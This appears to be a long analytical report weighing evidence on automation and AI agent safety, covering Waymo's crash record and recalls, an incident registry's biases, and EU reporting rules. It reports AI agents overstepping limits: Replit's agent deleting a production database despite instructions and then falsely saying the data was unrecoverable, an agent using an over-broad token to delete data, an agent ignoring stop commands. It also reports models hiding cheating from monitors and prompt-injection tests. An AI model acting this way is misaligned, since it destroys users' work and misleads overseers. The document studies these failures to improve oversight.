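A headline about 182 injury crashes involving driverless cars would sound alarming. Whether it should depends entirely on how far the cars drove.

| Miles driven | Injury crashes | Crashes per million miles | Compared with human drivers (3.77) |
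| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 million | 182 | 9.1 | More than twice as high |
| 48 million | 182 | 3.8 | About the same |
| 271.3 million | 182 | 0.67 | 82% lower |

The last row is Waymo's actual record, while the first two are hypothetical.

### Objections to the comparison

The benchmark includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, and people in old cars. Critics can fairly ask whether a driverless taxi should have to beat a sober professional in a new car instead. Waymo replies that its comparison measures the effect on the roads as they are, and that nobody publishes the crashes and mileage of taxi or ride-hailing drivers in enough detail. Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re did make a comparison with newer cars. Over 25 million miles, Waymo had 90% fewer injury claims than human-driven cars from the model years 2018 to 2021.

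To match Waymo's rate, a group of careful drivers would need 82% fewer injury crashes than average. Careful drivers are safer than average, but a gap that large seems unlikely, because they can't prevent all the crashes that other people cause. The average driver is also the right benchmark for deciding whether a city is safer with these taxis, though a sober professional driver would be a better benchmark for a passenger choosing between a Waymo and an ordinary taxi.

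The adjustment for unreported crashes is less certain because it applies a national estimate to individual cities. Without it, the injury rate for human drivers would be about 2.6 per million miles, and Waymo's reduction would be 74% rather than 82%.

Location makes a bigger difference. Waymo's injury rate varies fairly little between cities, from 0.52 in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles, while the human benchmark ranges from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. The reduction is therefore 90% in San Francisco but only 65% in Los Angeles. A city considering driverless taxis should look at results from places with similar streets rather than the overall figure.

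The comparison also excludes freeways, where Waymo had driven too few miles to compare, and none of the five areas gets much snow. The results are therefore weak evidence about driving at freeway speeds or in snowy winters. The comparison does not adjust for the time of day either, although crash rates are generally higher late at night.

Waymo's own staff did the analysis, and the company gains if its cars look safe. But Waymo published the method in peer-reviewed journals, and anyone can download its data and match each crash to NHTSA's records. Outsiders cannot check the mileage as easily. But to hide a crash rate as high as human drivers' rate, Waymo would have to overstate its miles more than fivefold or conceal about 840 injury crashes, and Cruise could not keep the details of a single crash secret for a month. Company bias might have shifted the result by several percentage points,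 but it is very unlikely to explain all of it.

Waymo has clearly driven far enough for a difference in injury crash rates to show up. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a US campaign group, objects that the company has driven only about 0.004% of the distance Americans drive in one year, according to thevergetoday. This is a weak argument because detecting a difference doesn't require a fixed share of national mileage, just as a pollster doesn't need to interview a fixed share of the population.

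The group has a stronger case on deaths. Waymo accepts that it has not driven enough miles to compare fatal crashes separately. About 1.3 people die for every 100 million miles that Americans drive. By the rule of three, even a record of no deaths in 271.3 million miles would be compatible with a true rate of up to 1.1 per 100 million, barely below that average. The national figure includes rural roads and freeways, so it isn't a fair benchmark for city streets, but the comparison shows how little we can conclude from the record so far. A fall in deaths is still likely, because serious injuries have fallen sharply and the same kinds of crash cause both.

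### Driving past stopped school buses

US drivers must generally stop for a school bus with flashing red lights, because children may be about to cross the road. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars began driving on too early after stopping or slowing down for these buses.

Waymo explained the cause in its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The cars had a feature that kept them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. It had caused no such trouble until a software release dated 20 August changed how the cars predicted other road users' actions. After that, the software sometimes treated a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car moved off to clear the way. Both the feature and the new prediction method may have seemed reasonable when engineers considered them separately.

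Waymo first recorded the behaviour on 22 September. It began installing a fix on 5 November, finished on 17 November and decided on a formal recall on 2 December. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles, all of which had the fault. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

Unlike most recalls, a recall of driving software does not require owners to take their cars to a garage. Waymo owns all the cars and had updated them before it filed the recall papers. This speed is a major advantage, but a single software release had also given thousands of cars the same fault.

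The crash comparison could not reveal the problem, because nobody was hurt. It also combines every version of Waymo's software, so a release that caused a few extra crashes would hardly change the average. Austin's school district documented 19 violations, including one in which a car stopped briefly and then moved off while a student was in the street. Parents there had good reason to worry about such behavior, even though the cars almost never crash.

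Austin's schools still counted five more incidents in November after Waymo said it had updated the software, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). On 24 November, an NHTSA official asked whether Waymo would stop driving while children were travelling to and from school, as the district had requested (Topka, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, 2025).

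A later case had a different cause. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo in Austin stopped correctly for a school bus, then sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker wrongly answered no, and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. This preliminary account comes from *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal body that investigates transport accidents.

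Here the car was correctly waiting until a remote worker's input led it to leave, so the recall's software change could not have prevented this dangerous move. A better design would take into account that leaving too early could kill a child, while waiting too long for a bus delays a passenger by a minute. The car should therefore keep waiting if its own sensors detect flashing lights, even when a remote worker disagrees.

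Five human drivers passed the same bus during that stop, four of them before the remote worker replied. Waymo believes that its update made its cars better than people at this task, and the Austin stop makes that plausible. But one stop isn't enough to calculate a rate, so Waymo would need to publish how many stopped school buses its cars meet and how many they pass. School districts could work out the same figures for human drivers from their bus cameras.

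On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry covering 2,895 vehicles into whether the recall had worked. Most of the incidents it is examining happened after Waymo had finished installing the fix, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it had received no school bus citations since March (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo*, 2026). That is encouraging, but many violations never lead to a citation, and schools were closed for the summer during part of that period.

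### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo had a similar problem on freeways, which its crash comparison excludes. In June 2026 it recalled thousands of cars after some had driven past ramp-closure signs into construction zones, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. The cars kept doing this, and Waymo recorded eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, when its cars entered a construction zone south of San Francisco. In another incident, a Waymo tried to overtake police cars that were deliberately slowing traffic.

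California's DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways from 11 November, calling its cars an "imminent hazard to public safety" (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo then suspended freeway trips in its other cities. None of the 11 incidents caused a collision or an injury.

Later that month Waymo issued two recalls on the same day, and each appears to cover its whole fleet of 4,488 cars. One concerned cars that did not stay stopped when police officers signalled by hand, a fault Waymo had already fixed with new software. The other concerned the closed lanes, for which Waymo has no final fix, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). For now, Waymo has removed the cars' ability to use freeways.

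The DMV was right to act before anyone was hurt. Construction workers on foot have almost no protection from a car at freeway speed, and the earlier recall had not stopped the incidents. The ban is also narrow, since it removes one permission and leaves the cars on city streets, where there is good evidence that they are safer than human drivers.

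## What a registry of 487 agent incidents can and cannot show

Nobody publishes the equivalent of Waymo's mileage for AI agents in general, so researchers have to work with lists of failures. The September 2026 version of one such list, the Agent Incident Registry, contains 487 records of events disclosed since 2022. The registry can't show how risky any type of agent is. More autonomous agents appear to do more harm in its records, mostly because of how the events became public. The registry is more useful for finding out how agents fail and what to test.

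### From 602 candidates to 487 records

Kumar and colleagues searched 17 kinds of source, including incident databases, security advisories, academic demonstrations, press reports and legal records, and found 602 candidates. The same event often appeared in several places, so they looked for shared identifiers, quotations and dates, and for similar titles. One person reviewed every proposed match and merged 115 duplicates, which left 487 records.

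Each record needs a source the team could retrieve and a word-for-word quotation that establishes the event. The team left out another 52 leads because they had no retrievable source. But a quotation proves only that somebody made a claim. The registry includes the Replit deletion, for example, but most of the detail about it comes from one customer.

A record can cover a single event, a whole attack campaign or one vulnerability, regardless of how many people it affected, so the number of records doesn't measure the amount of harm. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) gives an extreme example from another catalogue, the AI Incident Database. The paper reports two entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025 in which chatbots had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. But the estimated number of harmful conversations behind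 those entries rose from two to between 10,014 and 110,025, because a few of the 2025 entries each described large numbers of users.

The registry also labels how each event became public, which turns out to matter more than anything else about it.

| Disclosure route | What happened | Records | Records with harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In the wild | Someone attacked a real system, or tried to | 110 | 92 |
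| Safety failure | The system failed with no attacker involved | 92 | 87 |
| Responsible disclosure | Someone reported a weakness in a released product | 199 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | Researchers showed that an attack could work | 86 | 3 |

The first two routes, which can be called field events, account for 202 records, of which 89% involved harm to a real party. For the other two routes, the figure is under 2%. This is nearly true by definition, since a researcher who reports a weakness before anyone exploits it has usually harmed nobody. The few exceptions include a demonstration that ran the researchers' code on the computers of 16 people who had not agreed to take part.

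The labels are less reliable than the quotations. One person assigned or settled them all, and a second person checked every record but could see the first person's labels. This check could catch mistakes but could not measure whether two people working separately would agree. In 113 records, it is debatable whether the agent itself acted or, for example, a person acted on its output.

Kumar and colleagues, who wrote the registry, also have a commercial interest, because their employer sells security products for agents and gains if agents look dangerous. They disclose this and warn repeatedly against treating their counts as measures of risk, which suggests their aim was not simply to frighten customers. The interest could still have influenced which events they looked for and how they labelled the difficult ones. They plan to have people independent of the employer handle corrections, but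 that process was not yet running in September.

### Does more autonomy mean more harm?

In 336 of the records, a generative AI system took the action itself. Kumar and colleagues sorted these by autonomy level. The share with harm was 8% for both assistants and approval-gated agents, 24% for semi-autonomous agents and 54% for fully autonomous ones.

Splitting the records into field events and everything else shows why it is wrong to conclude that a fully autonomous agent is almost seven times as dangerous as one that asks for approval.

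| Autonomy level | Records | With harm | Field events | Field events with harm | Other records with harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Assistant | 83 | 7 (8%) | 7 (8%) | 6 of 7 | 1 of 76 |
| Approval-gated | 25 | 2 (8%) | 2 (8%) | 2 of 2 | 0 of 23 |
| Semi-autonomous | 169 | 40 (24%) | 52 (31%) | 40 of 52 | 0 of 117 |
| Fully autonomous | 59 | 32 (54%) | 33 (56%) | 30 of 33 | 2 of 26 |

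Across levels of autonomy, the share of records with harm closely follows the share that are field events. At every level, most field events involved harm and almost none of the other records did. Fully autonomous agents look worse mainly because researchers' findings make up less than half of their records, compared with 92% of the records for assistants. The disclosure route is linked to both autonomy and harm, so it can create a correlation between them, which statisticians call confounding.

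If researchers published 200 more demonstrations of attacks on fully autonomous agents, and none caused harm, the share of records with harm would fall from 54% to 12% even though no agent had become safer.

To remove the effect of the disclosure route, Kumar and colleagues recalculated the shares for all 487 records as if every autonomy level had the same mix of routes, a method called standardisation. They got 42%, 41%, 34% and 45%, from the least to the most autonomous level. These figures aren't directly comparable with the 8% to 54% above, which come from the smaller group of 336 records. A rougher calculation for those 336, using only the split between field events and the rest, gives about 25%, 28%, 22% and 31%. The steep rise disappears in both cases. The figures for approval-gated agents are especially uncertain because that group contains only two field events.

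The standardised figures do not show that autonomy is harmless either. If fully autonomous agents caused ten times as many accidents, the registry would gain many more field events at that level of autonomy. Standardisation would remove most of this increase as a difference in the mix of routes, so the adjusted figures would still look similar. Kumar and colleagues are right that the adjustment cannot reveal cause and effect, and the registry is the wrong kind of evidence for judging whether autonomy causes harm.

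The share of records involving harm also depends heavily on who publishes. One independent research website supplied 75 of the 336 records, and none of the 75 involved harm. Excluding that site would raise the share from 24% to 31%, and excluding the ten largest sources would raise it to 40%.

The share of records that involve harm does not measure how risky a system is. For example, the full catalogue includes 44 records about physical autonomous systems that do not use generative AI, and 43 of them (98%) involved harm, but Waymo's driverless cars have far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers.

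### Evidence that could settle the question

*Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (Srivastava and Sah, 2026) describes the data needed to test properly how autonomy affects harm. To reliably detect a threefold difference in harm, researchers would need more than 500 incidents, including at least 75 from systems with little automation. They would also need a count of all the systems in use and expert judgments of the level of automation. The registry's 487 incidents are close to the required number, but it has no count of systems in use, and adding more incidents would not provide one.

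A bank could get better evidence from its own approval threshold. Suppose an agent can make payments of up to $10,000 on its own but needs a person's approval for larger ones. Payments of $9,900 and $10,100 should be very similar apart from the approval. If mistaken payments are much more common just below the threshold, approval is probably preventing some mistakes above it. Srivastava and Sah suggest this method, known as regression discontinuity, for rules that require human review above a set value. The method would fail if staff or agents split large payments to avoid review, so the bank would have to check for that first.

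In the same paper, Srivastava and Sah also estimate a probability of failure from a single incident, Knight Capital's loss of $440 million. They assume a maximum exposure of $500 million and a 90% chance that a failure would cause harm, and calculate that each software deployment had about a 98% chance of failing. Knight would not have lasted until 2012 if nearly all of its deployments had failed. The estimate is too high because they chose Knight for its failure and treated the loss on its worst day as an average.

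### Six filters between a failure and a record

A harmful event appears in a public registry only if someone notices the harm, connects it to an AI system and records it. The event must then become public, the registry's team must find it, and it must fit their definition of an agent incident.

The table compares two imaginary sectors, one of delivery robots and one of agents that handle loan applications. Each sector completes the same number of tasks and causes 1,000 harmful events, so their true rates of harm are identical.

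| Filter | Delivery robots: events left | Loan agents: events left |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All harmful events | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Detection: someone notices the harm | 900 | 200 |
| Attribution: someone connects it to the AI | 900 | 100 |
| Recording: someone documents it | 800 | 80 |
| Disclosure: it becomes public | 400 | 8 |
| Capture: the registry's search finds it | 300 | 4 |
| Scope: it meets the registry's definition | 300 | 2 |

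The registry would contain 150 times as many records about delivery robots as about loan agents. A regulator who relied on it might restrict the robots and not the loan agents.

Errors are hardest to detect when the wrong result looks normal. If a loan agent reads someone else's credit file, for example, the applicant may just think she was unlucky.

It can be hard to tell whose agent was responsible, even after a dramatic event. On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it, but OpenAI did not reveal until 21 July that its own agents were responsible. Arnold and Llerena (2026) recount the case in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* and argue that it shows the need for better rules on sharing information. Most victims have less technical expertise than Hugging Face, and a company whose agent caused the harm may not come forward.

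Whether an incident is recorded depends on whether the firm's logs are usable. Guda and colleagues describe a consumer lender where nobody could at first match the logs to individual cases. A wrong decision there could have produced plenty of data without leaving a record that anyone could investigate.

The registry misses many events because companies rarely publicise their own failures. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,901 AI incidents with the SEC filings of the companies involved. The companies themselves reported fewer than 2% of the incidents. Their filings mentioned the general type of risk for 67% of system failures, but for only 2% of harms to society, such as damage to the supply of reliable information. SEC filings exist to inform investors, so a company has little reason to mention harm that costs it nothing.

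Databases built from news reports have a similar problem. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) reports that the AI Incident Database began in 2023 to record official responses from developers and users of AI systems, but only 5.8% of new incidents had one. Journalists can report that an agent deleted a database but may be unable to find out which instruction or permission made the deletion possible.

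Kumar and colleagues searched in English and relied partly on English summaries of events reported in other languages, so the registry probably misses failures that only local newspapers covered.

The registry's definition also excludes older, non-generative systems that decide eligibility, so a conventional credit-scoring model that wrongly rejected thousands of people would not appear. This is a reasonable limit for a catalogue of agents, but readers can infer very little about automated lending as a whole from a low count for lending.

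The FDA's device reports pass through several of the same filters, despite mandatory reporting by manufacturers.

### Changes over time

Filters can change from year to year, so a rising count does not necessarily mean that danger is rising. Mengesha and colleagues point out that a raw count combines how often people report incidents, how much they use AI and how often that use causes harm. They propose estimating the changes in harm and in use separately, then comparing them.

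If harmful payments rise by 50% while the number of payments made by agents doubles, the share of payments that are harmful has fallen by a quarter. This comparison can work even if most incidents go unreported, as long as the unreported share stays about the same. It would be misleading if a famous failure doubled journalists' interest in the subject and they reported a larger share of incidents.

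Mengesha and colleagues recommend giving no estimate when the data are so poor that the plausible range spans more than a factor of 100. That is good advice for most agents in banks and hospitals now, because outsiders don't know how often these agents fail or how much work they do.

### Bounds for unreported events

Recorded incidents still set a minimum for how many occurred. If a bank makes a million payments through an agent and reliable records show six harmful errors, the true rate is at least six per million. The bank cannot set a useful maximum unless it knows something about the errors it missed. If an audit of randomly chosen payments showed that staff record at least one in five harmful errors, the rate would be at most about 30 per million.

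Researchers can also calculate how far missing events could change a comparison. Srivastava and Sah suggest using bounds developed by the economist Charles Manski. Researchers would assume first that none of the missing events involved harm, and then that all of them did.

Let *p* be the share of recorded events that involved harm and *u* the share of all events that nobody recorded. The share of all events that involved harm then lies between (1 − *u*)*p* and (1 − *u*)*p* + *u*. The registry's raw figures for the 336 records give the following ranges.

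| Events missing from each group | Approval-gated: true share with harm | Fully autonomous: true share with harm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 8% | 54% |
| 20% | 6–26% | 43–63% |
| 50% | 4–54% | 27–77% |
| 90% | 1–91% | 5–95% |

If more than about 32% of events are missing from both groups, the ranges overlap and the true order could be the reverse of the recorded one. The missing share is probably much larger. Even perfect records would give only the share of events that involved harm, not the chance that an agent causes harm when someone uses it.

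These bounds are deliberately pessimistic. They assume that every missing event in one group was harmful and every missing event in the other was harmless, which is very unlikely. A researcher could narrow them with good evidence about what goes unreported, but any narrower range depends on guesswork until then.

Using the 115 duplicates to estimate the total number of incidents would make the lists look far more complete than they are. The method comes from ecologists, who estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching and marking some, then checking how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. If two independent searches each found 100 incidents and 20 appeared in both, the estimated total would be about 500. But incident sources aren't independent. Newspapers copy one another and databases collect newspaper stories, so the sources tend to include the same famous events and miss the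 same obscure ones.

### What a useful incident report contains

Most public reports omit the facts an investigator would need most. The registry has no information about tool permissions for any of its 487 records, and too little about reversibility and financial loss to analyse either. For 390 records, the sources do not show whether a safeguard worked. The registry therefore can't show whether approval requirements or narrow permissions prevent harm, which is what a bank or clinic would most want to learn from it.

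*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) proposes that investigators have access to activity logs, information about the system and information about its tools. The table adds three items that would help people compare cases, and applies all six to the PocketOS deletion.

| What to report | Why it matters | PocketOS |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Activity log, with the user's request and each action | Shows where the agent departed from its task | It hit a credential mismatch during routine work and tried to fix it |
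| Model, instructions and connecting software | Lets others try to reproduce the failure | Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Tools and permissions | Shows what the agent could reach | A token that opened the whole account |
| Human approval | Shows how autonomous the agent was in practice | Written rules barred destructive commands that the user had not requested |
| Harm and recovery | Separates lasting loss from disruption | The host recovered the data, but rental firms lost a working weekend |
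| Amount of use | Allows someone to calculate a rate | Unknown |

Ezell and colleagues divide the causes of an incident into three groups. System factors include the model's training and its standing instructions. Contextual factors include an unclear request, a faulty tool or excessive access. Cognitive errors are mistakes in how the agent understands a situation or decides what to do. The PocketOS failure involved at least a cognitive error and a contextual factor, because the agent made a bad decision and the token gave it enough access to carry it out. Blaming only the model would leave the token available to other agents.

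Many agents write out their reasoning as they work, and investigators should have those notes. They are usually more informative than an explanation the agent produces afterwards, such as the Replit agent's message that it had panicked. But the notes can still mislead, so investigators should compare them with what the agent did. Ezell and colleagues cite research in which penalising a model for reasoning about cheating led it to hide the behaviour instead of stopping it.

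Detailed logs can contain medical records or bank details, so companies can't simply publish them. Ezell and colleagues therefore separate what belongs in every report from what companies should keep and give to investigators on request. This seems sensible, but only if someone has the authority to make the request, as the SEC had with Knight.

### The EU's duty to report serious incidents

The European Union's AI Act contains a reporting duty that could eventually provide much better evidence. Under Article 73, companies that provide high-risk AI systems must report serious incidents to national authorities. DLA Piper (2025) sets out the definition, which covers:

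- death or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

A provider normally has 15 days to report an incident after learning of it, according to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents*. The limit is 10 days if the incident may have caused a death, and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The first report can be incomplete, but the provider must then investigate promptly. The European Commission's draft guidance also bars the provider from changing the system in a way that could affect the investigation without telling the authorities. That rule would be valuable for agents because a quick software update can erase the conditions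 that caused a failure.

The reporting duty formally took effect on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*, but it probably has nothing to apply to until the rules that determine which systems are high-risk also take effect. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed those rules in July. They now start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit assessment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, the National Law Review explains.

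The amended law also exempts most high-risk systems that are already on the market when the rules start, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. A bank that keeps using an old credit system might therefore generate no reports for years, but that would not show that the system is safe.

Even after 2028, many agent failures will fall outside the duty. Coding agents like those at Replit and PocketOS are unlikely to count as high-risk, and so is an agent that only pays a bank's suppliers. Only large-scale breaches of fundamental rights will count, according to A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents*. One example in the draft is credit scoring that excludes people whose names come from certain regions. Giving a single applicant a false reason for a refusal would not qualify.

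Failures that involve several companies' agents may be missed too. Tech Policy Press' *EU regulations are not ready for multiagent AI incidents* compares them to the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading systems reacted to one another and share prices collapsed within minutes. In such a failure, each provider could honestly report that its own system worked as designed. The article argues that the guidance should explicitly cover such interactions, and it is right, because otherwise perhaps nobody would feel responsible for reporting them.

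Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. OpenAI told the office about the Hugging Face attack. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the company had to report that attack, but that future incidents may escape the requirement.

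The EU rules will make it more likely that someone records a failure and tells an authority. They will do less to inform the public, because reports will go to different authorities and, as Mengesha and colleagues note, nobody has a duty to combine or publish them. To calculate failure rates, the authorities would also need figures on how much people use each system. Publishing anonymised totals alongside those figures would take little effort and be very useful.

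Insurers may be able to calculate incident rates sooner, since they know both what their customers claim and how many customers they cover. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) calls on insurers to build a shared incident database, and on governments to require disclosure of severe incidents and set up an anonymous voluntary reporting scheme modelled on NASA's. The lead author works for a company that insures AI, so he has an interest in this market growing, but pooling claims has worked before. The report cites the Closed Claims Project, which used data from medical malpractice claims to improve practices and helped reduce deaths.

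### What incident reports do well

One well-documented event proves that a failure can happen. After the Replit deletion, no bank can reasonably assume that an agent will always follow a written instruction to change nothing. This conclusion doesn't depend on a failure rate, so even a thousand cases in which an agent followed the instruction would not overturn it.

A detailed report can also identify fixable causes of a failure. Richards and colleagues describe a study of the first pedestrian death involving an autonomous vehicle, which identified 24 sources of risk in the technology and the organisation behind it. The researcher could do this because official investigators had published their findings, which rarely happens with other AI incidents. A company may learn more from one thorough investigation than from many brief news stories.

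Incident reports are also useful for finding gaps in testing. Kumar and colleagues compared their registry with InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 test cases in which an attacker hides an instruction in the data that a tool returns to an agent. The cases correspond to only three of the registry's 12 types of system, and none of them tests what an agent does when there is no attacker. An agent could pass all 1,054 and still delete a live database by mistake. The registry contains 92 failures in which there was no attacker, and 87 of them involved harm.

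It is better to turn individual failures into tests than to base the number of tests of each kind on the number of records, because the reporting filters affect those numbers too. Kumar and colleagues suggest varying an agent's workload and permissions, the state of the system it works on, and how it recovers from problems.

For example, a bank could recreate the Replit failure on a copy of its own database. It would tell the agent not to change anything, then make some queries return no results and record whether the agent ran a destructive command. If the agent did so in 6 out of 300 attempts, the failure rate under those conditions would be 2%, which the bank could not have learned from any incident report. The bank would still need to find out how often those conditions occur in its daily work.

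## Failure modes that recur across the cases

Most of what went wrong at Knight Capital, Replit and Cruise has also gone wrong with older automation. Systems had more access than they needed or acted faster than people could respond, and the people meant to check them often did not. AI adds two problems that are much smaller in fixed software. It can misinterpret a situation and act confidently on the mistake, and generative AI can give a plausible but false account of what it did.

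### Access wider than the task

PocketOS is the clearest case of excessive access, because a token meant for managing web addresses could also delete the company's live data. Replit's agent could reach a production database, and the consumer lender's agents used general service accounts. A customer who shares her bank login gives an agent almost all the access she has. Knight's router needed permission to trade, but nothing limited how much of the firm's money it could commit.

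Utah's prescription trial and IDx-DR don't show this failure, because each system can do only one narrow job. Either can still harm a patient by making a mistake in that job.

Excessive access is an old problem in computer security, and the usual remedy of giving each program only the access its job requires works for agents too. Spare permissions that did no harm with older software are a greater risk with an agent, because it may use access nobody expected it to use. An ordinary script would probably have stopped at PocketOS's credential mismatch, but the agent looked for another way and found the token. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a near miss inside the company. Someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, and it chose a role with full control of the account before an automated check stopped it.

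### Actions too fast to stop

Knight's router made about 1,500 trades a second, and the PocketOS deletion took nine seconds. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study of 695 AI incidents, describes a similar case at a financial services firm. Someone got an agent to export 45,000 customer records by phrasing the request as routine administration. Nobody had to approve the export, and the firm logged it only after the data had left.

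Noticing a problem in time does not prevent harm if the stop control fails. A director at Meta watched an agent delete emails from her inbox and repeatedly used her phone to tell it to stop, but it continued. By the time she reached her computer and ended the program, it had deleted more than 200 emails.

This failure is common to all automation. The SEC warned in its Knight order that speed can turn a manageable error into an extreme event. Most AI agents are far slower than Knight's router.

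In Utah, by contrast, a pharmacist has time to question a renewal, and a case of retinopathy that IDx-DR misses may take years to cause blindness. The difficulty in both cases is noticing the error. Waymo's school bus fault falls in between. Nobody could have stopped a car as it moved off, but the company had weeks to correct the software.

### Acting on a wrong reading

A Cruise car and a Waymo car each did something that would have been reasonable if its software's assessment of the situation had been correct. The Cruise car pulled over because its detection system did not register that a pedestrian was underneath it, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. Waymo's software treated a car waiting for a school bus as one that was blocking the bus.

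An agent can misread a request. A journalist asked OpenAI's Operator agent to find cheap eggs, and it bought a dozen for about $31. Google's Antigravity agent was supposed to clear one project's temporary files but deleted a whole section of the user's drive.

Knight doesn't fit this pattern because its router ran its code exactly as written, without interpreting anything. Fixed software can also do the wrong thing in situations its designers didn't foresee, but its errors are easier to find in tests because they repeat.

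A system is safer if it can decline to act when it is unsure. IDx-DR rejects unclear photographs, and Utah's AI passes difficult cases to a doctor. This only helps when the system detects its own uncertainty, which Cruise's car failed to do.

### Approval that does not check

Many firms rely on human approval to catch the errors described above. Automation bias, or trusting a machine too readily, makes that approval less reliable. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, studies in settings such as aviation also found this bias with automated systems that used no AI.

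In the largest experiment on agents, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of testers blocked it. About 17% blocked it when it appeared early in a session, but only about 5% did after 50 or more earlier requests.

Anthropic published these results to promote an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also had none of their own data at risk, so a programmer protecting a live database would probably do better. The decline during a session is more worrying, although boredom among paid testers may have exaggerated it. In normal use, people approve 97% of the requests from Anthropic's coding agent, which proves little because most requests are harmless. But they reject 39% of the plans it presents, so they may pay more attention when the agent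 asks about a whole task instead of a single command.

Some people stop reviewing what agents do altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the agent's request for approval did not make clear what the command would do.

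A request for permission can also look harmless when an earlier step has made it unsafe. Suppose a user allows an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent copies the raw invoices into a file and then asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is correct, and the request doesn't show what the file contains.

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested 80 volunteers on requests that included cases like this. Each person judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe.

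| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time per decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The user's restriction and a log of every step | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with the combined effect spelled out | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Showing reviewers more information seems to help a lot. The gap between the two fuller displays could be due to chance, since the 95% interval runs from about 20 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals to 4 points more. Even with the best display, the volunteers approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests, and reviewing a hundred requests at 33 seconds each would take 55 minutes. Real reviewers may also be less alert than these volunteers, because far fewer than half of the requests they see are unsafe.

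Wrong AI advice can mislead experts too. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The most experienced group rated 82% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figure fell from 80% to 20%. Training did not remove the problem in a trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a 20-hour course on using AI. Those who received deliberately wrong advice in half of their cases scored 14 percentage points lower on diagnosis than the others, according to *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*.

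Some evidence suggests that automation bias is not universal. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four used experts doing tasks that resembled their real work, while five of the nine used online workers with no stake in the outcome. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial with real patients in which doctors' notes looked much the same whether or not a chatbot had prepared the consultation. That is good evidence that the doctors were not copying the chatbot's output wholesale, but doctors could still accept an occasional wrong suggestion.

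The most likely explanation is that people check better when the task is their own job and they are responsible for the result. The Utah case fits this explanation. The reviewing doctors were clearly not approving everything automatically, though nobody knows how many errors they missed. Warnings about accuracy can also help. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a trial of 72 doctors, such warnings raised diagnostic scores by 7.6 points when half of the AI's advice was wrong.

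Human input can even make things worse, as when a Waymo worker wrongly told a car that a school bus had no active signals. At Knight, nobody approved individual orders, but staff ignored the warning emails much as people click through permission requests. IDx-DR cannot fail this way because no doctor reviews its reading.

### False and missing accounts

Replit's agent told its user that he could not recover his data, when he could. Giving a persuasive but false explanation is the failure most specific to generative AI. Older software can keep a poor log or none, and Knight's monitoring tool gave inaccurate figures when volumes were high, but such software doesn't produce explanations of this kind. Driverless cars and IDx-DR don't write explanations.

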